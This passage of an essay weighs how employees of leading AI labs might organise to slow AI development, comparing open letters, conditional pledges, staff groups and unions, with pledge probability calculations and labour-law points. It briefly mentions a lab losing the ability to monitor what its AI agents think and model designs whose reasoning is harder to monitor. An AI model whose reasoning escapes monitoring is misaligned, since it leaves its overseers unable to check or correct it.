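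Coxon's case falls in between. Alexander could say that Plan C lost a skilled researcher from one of the labs it depends on. But Coxon had concluded that this lab was not acting responsibly either, and if he was right, the plan was already in trouble. He had good reason to leave, but that does not show he had a duty to. He more clearly had a duty to tell people what he believed, because the danger he described threatened them too. Hubinger and Marks said what they believed without leaving, but they were responding to him, so his resignation may have made it easier for them to speak. Coxon asked other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions", which they can do without quitting. In November he pledged to donate his equity so that he would not profit from the race he had left.

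### Blame and excuses

Suppose a researcher never tries to organise anything, and an accident happens that an organised group would probably have prevented. She is to blame for not trying if she could have taken a step that had some chance of helping and required no more sacrifice than we could reasonably ask of her, and she knew this or should have known it.

Ignorance excuses a person unless she brought it on herself. Somebody who maintains payroll software for a lab may have no way of knowing that the lab's monitoring tool is faulty. But a researcher who skips her colleagues' meeting about the fault so that she won't hear about it can't plead ignorance afterwards. Since the Hugging Face attack and the July letter, hardly anyone who trains models at a leading lab can claim not to know that her colleagues are worried.

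Fear of reprisal is a better excuse for avoiding public steps than private ones. The fear is often reasonable. Zvi's *AI #189* mentions that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October, which probably made others more afraid. Some legal threats have become weaker. *Habryka's Shortform Feed* quotes a statement from Anthropic that it was removing non-disparagement terms (promises not to criticise the company) from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised concerns about safety at Anthropic. A researcher who fears for her job can reasonably avoid speaking publicly, but that fear does not excuse never mentioning her worries to a colleague she trusts. Cultural pressure is a weaker excuse than a threat of dismissal, because people can usually tolerate some disapproval.

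A researcher who depends heavily on her employer can lose far more than a colleague by taking the same step. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who loses her job generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. Another researcher may need the lab's health insurance for a sick child. Neither is obliged to risk dismissal for a small chance of slowing the field.

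A researcher may also believe that any attempt to organise would fail, which excuses her if she has grounds for believing it. If she has asked a dozen colleagues and they all refused, she has done enough for now. If she has only assumed that nobody would join her, she may be one of many people who keep quiet because the others do. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes Ruxandra Teslo telling a reporter that some people who create AI want an external force to stop them but feel they can't stop on their own. They may be right that they can't, but they can still find out who else feels the same way.

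A researcher who stays for Alexander's reasons is claiming to do the right thing, not offering an excuse. She should be able to say what her presence changes and what would persuade her to leave. Writing this down in advance would help, since a high salary and unvested shares make it easy to find reasons to stay another year.

Excuses can also run out. An engineer who kept quiet because of her visa should think again once she has permanent residence.

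## Letters, pledges, staff groups and unions compared

A researcher who finds twenty colleagues willing to act could circulate an open letter, collect conditional pledges, start a staff group or bring in a union. Employees of AI labs have tried or proposed each of these since 2023.

### Five tests

1. Whom does it include? To slow one lab, it needs people whom the lab cannot easily replace. To slow the field, it needs such people at several labs.
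2. Can it decide? A group that can make new decisions can respond to events, and it can have duties of its own.
3. Does it bind its members? A decision achieves little if everyone who voted against it ignores it.
4. Does it protect them? Many people will not risk a job or a visa for something that could not help them keep it.
5. Does it answer to outsiders? Most of the people whom a dangerous model could harm do not work at a lab, and staff who own shares in their employer may want different things from them.

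The table gives the usual answers. A bargaining unit is the set of workers for whom a recognised union negotiates.

| Form | Includes | Decides | Binds | Protects | Answers to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Anyone who accepts the text | No | No | Only through numbers or anonymity | Anyone can read it, but nobody has to answer questions |
| Conditional pledge | People who would act if enough others did | Once, on terms fixed in advance | By promise | Until it takes effect, if names stay secret | Through public counts |
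| Informal staff group | Whoever joins | Yes, if it adopts a procedure | As far as members accept | Partly | Only if its own rules require it |
| Recognised union | Everyone in the bargaining unit, including those who voted against it | Yes | Yes, on matters in its agreement | More than the others | Mainly to its members |

### Open letters

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how powerful a letter can be. The board sacked Sam Altman on a Friday. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The directors at first seemed willing to test the threat, but Altman soon got his job back.

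The signatories had advantages that people worried about safety rarely have. Nearly everyone signed, one small board could grant their demand, and investors wanted the same thing. Microsoft had also promised a job to anyone who left. A rival lab would be unlikely to hire researchers who would still refuse to train a dangerous model.

The letter also did not clearly make OpenAI safer, since it strengthened the chief executive against the board whose job was to supervise him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names four of the company's more safety-minded employees who appear not to have signed, though one of them, Jan Leike, did call on the board to resign. By the following May, eight people known for their concern about safety had recently left, and OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them.

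In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, mostly of OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to accept open criticism and to stop using contracts or the threat of lost shares to silence criticism about risks. They also asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for labs not to punish people who went public if such channels failed or did not exist. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct and no law yet covered many of the risks. The list of names supports their complaint, since all four signatories still at OpenAI were anonymous and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name.

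A California law in force since January 2026 closes part of this gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who manage critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. It does not give the same protection to researchers who go to a newspaper or a private evaluator.

A letter can also help people at rival labs find out what the others think. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Google and OpenAI to accept military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused. Staff at both companies wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*). They urged their employers not to let the government use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human control. More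 than 200 people had signed by 27 February (Axios, 2026, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*), and nearly 900 by 10 March (Fortune, 2026).

In April, Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, so it could claim to have respected the letter. Some signatories would surely disagree, but the signatories had no procedure for deciding together whether Google had respected the letter, or what to do if it hadn't.

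### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter to the US government, appeared on July 28, about two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Its signatories wanted an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask any lab to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

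Zvi admires the wording because it let people sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. This helps explain why so many signed, but it also means we can infer from a signature only that someone wants a slowdown to be possible, not that they have agreed to one.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total was 1,224 the next day and 1,324 on 2 August, the figure Willison gives. Jasmine Wang, a signatory at OpenAI, later put the total at 1,386, about 95 per cent of which had arrived within the first week.

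Wang guessed that the signatories were 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading labs. This is probably too high, because it would mean that the labs had only about 14,000 to 17,000 employees between them. Andrew Trask, whose figures Zvi quotes, found over 26,000 people on LinkedIn at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operations. By his count, about 4 per cent of them had signed on the first day: 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google. But company totals include people in sales and administration, so the share of researchers who signed may be larger. Zvi also thinks that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people signed.

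The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. With managers on the list, a junior engineer had less to fear from signing. But a letter that an employer willingly endorses puts little pressure on that employer. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 people signed anonymously. They added to the total, but their colleagues could not tell whom to approach about a next step.

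The saved list also includes four people who left their companies separately. Jacob Coxon and Robert O'Callahan later quit, OpenAI dismissed Wang around the end of September, and Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over military contracts. When OpenAI dismissed Wang, more than 300 of her colleagues had signed the same letter, but none of them had the authority to call the others together or speak for them.

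### A promise that depends on others

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a pledge in which each researcher would promise to stop work on making models more capable for at least K months if at least N employees of every leading lab made the same promise. Participants could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but refuse to work on anything except safety. Until enough people had signed, a website would keep their names secret and publish a count for each lab without naming the labs.

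The condition protects a researcher from stopping alone. To see how much this is worth, suppose that a stop will succeed only if 51 people take part. Apart from her, 100 people might join, each with a probability of 0.4. She makes the difference only if exactly 50 of them do. The chance of this is

100! ÷ (50! × 50!) × 0.4⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵⁰ ≈ 1.03 per cent.

If she walks out regardless, she is certain to lose what walking out makes her give up, and she has a 1.03 per cent chance of tipping the result. Walking out is therefore worthwhile only if she values success at least about 97 times as much as what she gives up (1 ÷ 0.0103). The value she places on success may include what other people gain.

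If she makes the conditional promise instead, she bears the loss only if at least 50 of the others sign, and the chance of that is 2.71 per cent. Success then has to be worth only about 2.6 times the loss (2.71 ÷ 1.03).

| Chance that each of the others joins | Chance that she tips the result | Required value if she walks out regardless | Required value if she signs conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
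| 0.4 | 1.03% | 97 times her cost | 2.6 times her cost |
| 0.5 | 7.96% | 12.6 times her cost | 6.8 times her cost |

The condition helps less at 0.5. More than half the time, at least 50 others will sign. If the pledge takes effect, there is only a 15 per cent chance (7.96 ÷ 53.98) that her signature was needed, because usually more than 50 others will have signed. She may then be tempted to keep working, since nobody can make her stop and only her promise binds her. If many people do the same, the stop fails.

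These figures assume that people decide independently, that they are as likely to join with the condition as without it, that signing requires no sacrifice until the pledge takes effect, and that the pledge achieves nothing with fewer than 51 people and gains nothing from more. None of these assumptions is quite realistic, and the first matters a great deal. Researchers read the same news and watch one another, so their decisions are not fully independent. If she thought any number of others from 0 to 100 was equally likely to join, success would have to be worth 51 times her sacrifice even with the condition, and 101 times without it. The condition protects her when too few people join, but she still makes the sacrifice when so many join that she isn't needed.

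The risk of a leak also raises the required value. Suppose the chance of joining is again 0.4, but if the pledge never takes effect, there is a one in ten chance that her employer learns she signed and that this harms her as much as walking out would. The required value then rises from 2.6 to about 12 times the harm she would suffer by walking out. However, many people who would never walk out alone might sign a conditional pledge, so the condition itself should raise the number who join, a benefit the example does not count.

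According to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to check that someone works at a lab without alerting the lab. The proposal also requires enough signatures from each of seven labs, including two in China. Even if each lab independently had a 90 per cent chance of getting enough signatures, there would be only a 48 per cent chance that all seven did. The hardest American lab to get signatures from might be Elon Musk's xAI, whose absence from the July letter Zvi found conspicuous. One reader replied to the proposal that less careful labs were only two to five months behind, so a year's pause would need xAI's staff as well.

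The proposal suggests that even if the pledge never takes effect, it could help by showing that researchers are reluctant to act and that governments therefore should not leave the industry to regulate itself. That is possible, but a minister could just as easily conclude that researchers aren't very worried.

### Staff groups

Scott Alexander thinks worried researchers should stay at careful labs, and in November he argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that they should organise there. He thinks they don't need a recognised union. Two employees behind a sign that says "OpenAI Safety Union" would be a start, and they could call it a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. He says so few people can do this research that a lab would have to listen if a dozen of the best threatened to leave.

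Such a group could demand that the lab hire outside evaluators by a fixed date, or publish how it divides its computing power. Alexander thinks the group could be useful even at a lab whose staff trust their managers. A lab's promises are hard to believe because nobody inside can enforce them. They would be more credible if a staff group would protest publicly when the lab broke them. This is one of the few ways a staff group could serve outsiders as well as its members.

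He mentions an existing group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which supports interested employees and is looking into ways to do more. He doesn't say how large it is or how it makes decisions. If it mainly helps other people organise, it could be valuable without being able to make decisions for a lab's staff.

His argument is weakest on who would join. Safety researchers are the most likely to sign up, but a lab can release a model without them. It needs the people who train its next model if it wants to release it on time. OpenAI dismissed three well-known safety researchers in the autumn, although people with their skills are scarce. A group needs members from the training teams before it can rely on being hard to replace.

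Alexander suggests attracting such people by starting with the automation of AI research, which threatens both their jobs and everyone's safety. This would widen the group but could also divide it. If the lab guaranteed its researchers' jobs for five years, members who had joined to protect their jobs might be satisfied even though the danger remained.

### What American law allows

Alexander is broadly right that American employees can organise without a recognised union. The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", and two colleagues who complain together about their working conditions can qualify. But the Act excludes supervisors, including people who use independent judgement to direct others on the employer's behalf. Many senior researchers lead teams, so the Act may not protect some of the people whose departure would hurt a lab most.

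Legal protection also depends on the subject of the complaint. A protest against automating researchers' jobs is clearly linked to their working conditions. Alexander concedes that human extinction probably wouldn't count, because it would damage everything else just as much as working conditions at AI companies. But he argues that a lab would be reluctant to dismiss dozens of top researchers even if the law allowed it. That may be true of dozens, but it wouldn't protect the first two people to protest.

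An employer may also permanently replace employees who strike for better conditions, though it must normally offer them suitable vacancies later. A lab that creates a staff council itself risks breaking the Act, which forbids employers to dominate or finance an organisation that deals with them over working conditions.

Alexander's most ambitious idea is for staff at rival labs to make deals that their employers cannot. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise build it first. The researchers ask an employees' union at Anthropic whether its members would strike against the same design. If they would, both groups can refuse without fear of giving the other lab an advantage.

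The Supreme Court has given unions limited room for this sort of action. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Court protected a union from antitrust law as long as the union acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. If the two chief executives quietly encouraged the deal, a court might see an agreement between companies with employees as messengers. Alexander accepts that his example may be on the border of legality, but says he would still be excited to see it because a court case would bring publicity and take years. An engineer whose visa depends on her job might be less willing to risk a lawsuit.

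### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's staff in London want a recognised union mainly because of how armed forces use Google's AI. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a promise not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said the staff wanted to stop Israel and the US military from using Google AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

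Google refused to recognise the unions but agreed to negotiate through a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could turn to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can require an employer to recognise a union.

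The unions applied to the committee on 12 November. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot among roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. A CWU official complained that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it acted in good faith from the start. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) puts the number of staff at 1,200 and says the ballot had not yet been held on 1 December. She reports that the union will win if more people vote yes than no, but the organisers also hope that more than half the office will vote.

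A recognised union would do better than a letter on most of the tests. It could decide what to demand, and it would negotiate for the whole bargaining unit, including people who voted against it. British law also treats dismissal for union membership or activities as automatically unfair.

But winning the ballot would not give DeepMind's staff a say over military contracts. The statutory procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add other subjects, and Google has argued that employees cannot negotiate over which contracts or technologies they work on. Google would also not have to negotiate with a union over when to release a new model, though the union could ask and the publicity might help.

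The organisers also want a right to refuse certain work for ethical reasons. This is probably a better opening demand than ending a contract, because it is closer to an ordinary term of employment. That could matter in a strike, since British law protects unions only in disputes mainly about matters such as terms of employment, dismissals and discipline.

Liguori helped organise the drive before she resigned, and had come to think petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year", she says in HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She also made public a clause in DeepMind's contracts that bars researchers for life from criticising the company. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend existing contracts because of her campaign. The coming ballot may also have influenced managers.

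Other unions are now recruiting at Google in Britain. New rules have given unions a right of access to workplaces since 30 October, and Google has agreed to let the union Prospect hold sessions in its offices, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* reports that the agreement covers about 7,000 employees but excludes DeepMind. The right of access lets unions talk to employees but does not by itself let them negotiate on employees' behalf.

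DeepMind's organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy them. One organiser told Steinhorn that people at American labs seem more worried about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, but that this worry might be enough to start a movement there. The London drive shows that some lab employees will organise over how others use their work, but it is weaker evidence that they would organise to slow that work down.

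### The dismissals at OpenAI

People who organise also want to know what will happen if their employer objects. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 8 October the three, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying wrongdoing, and OpenAI replied the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

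In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It also mentions a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter, but doesn't say what it was. OpenAI insists that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so.

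Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the independent organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the company really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking its intellectual property.

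In their letter, the three say that board members and senior executives knew about their contacts with outsiders. They deny being the source of a press report about OpenAI's work on models that are harder to monitor. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that, by their account, Wang told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

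Alexander thinks the accusations now seem false, and thezvi reports that most outside commentators believe the researchers but accepts that OpenAI might have good reasons it cannot easily publish. Outsiders have no way to check, so neither account is established.

The effect on other employees is easier to judge, because it doesn't depend on who is right. If employees can't tell what the three did wrong, careful ones will avoid anything that resembles it, including useful conversations with METR. The researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with their recommendations, and it could publish such rules without discussing anybody's case.

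A recognised union could have helped here more than a letter or a pledge. In California, as in most of the United States, an employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. Union contracts usually require just cause and let an arbitrator overturn a dismissal. An arbitrator could have examined OpenAI's confidential evidence and heard the researchers' answer to it, which the public cannot do.

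Wang warned that others would lose their jobs in the same way unless employees took a stand. When thezvi wrote about the case, nobody still at OpenAI had commented. In 2023 the company's staff rallied behind Altman within a weekend, but at that time they had job offers from Microsoft and almost no colleagues opposed them.

### How each form fails

Letters, pledges, staff groups and unions tend to fail in different ways. A failing arrangement is easier to change before people come to trust it.

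| Form | Usual failure | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | The employer endorses it and carries on | Nobody can say what should happen next, or by when |
| Conditional pledge | One lab never reaches its number | That lab's count stops rising while the others grow |
| Staff group | The lab can do without its members | Nobody from the training teams has joined |
| Recognised union | It settles for better pay | Its negotiators stop raising safety demands |

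OpenAI's response to its dismissed researchers shows how easily a company can agree with a letter when it only has to support openness or the ability to monitor models in general terms. It is harder for a company to agree without acting if the signatories request a particular action by a particular date, such as written rules on outside contacts by the end of the month. Fewer people may sign such a letter, but they will know whether they got what they asked for.

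An employer can also make it harder for staff to find one another. After employees protested against Project Maven, an earlier military contract, Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to Fortune (2026). A later letter against military uses of its AI still gathered about a thousand signatures. Staff who rely on company systems to reach each other should exchange personal contact details in case the company closes those systems.

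A pledge should have an expiry date. Without one, a researcher may find herself committed two years after signing, when she has a new job or the danger looks different. An expiry date also gives the organisers a reason to ask why people at one lab have not signed, and perhaps to lower the number of signatures required or leave that lab out.

A staff group with broad membership can still fail if it never decides anything. It should be able to name a decision that some members opposed but accepted. Otherwise it may be a discussion club, which can be useful but should not claim to speak for the staff.

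The fifth test is the easiest to forget because the outsiders are not at the meeting. A staff group can publish its demands and reasons, disclose how many members own shares in the lab, and let someone with no stake in the company check its claims. A union properly puts its members' interests first, so people who want it to defend the public as well should write that into its aims before the first pay negotiation.

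Whichever form they choose, members should agree in advance what they will do if the lab dismisses one of them. They might collect money for a lawyer, jointly ask for written reasons for the dismissal, or refuse to take over the dismissed person's work. Agreeing will be harder after a security guard has taken a colleague's badge and walked him out of the building, as Korbak says happened to him.
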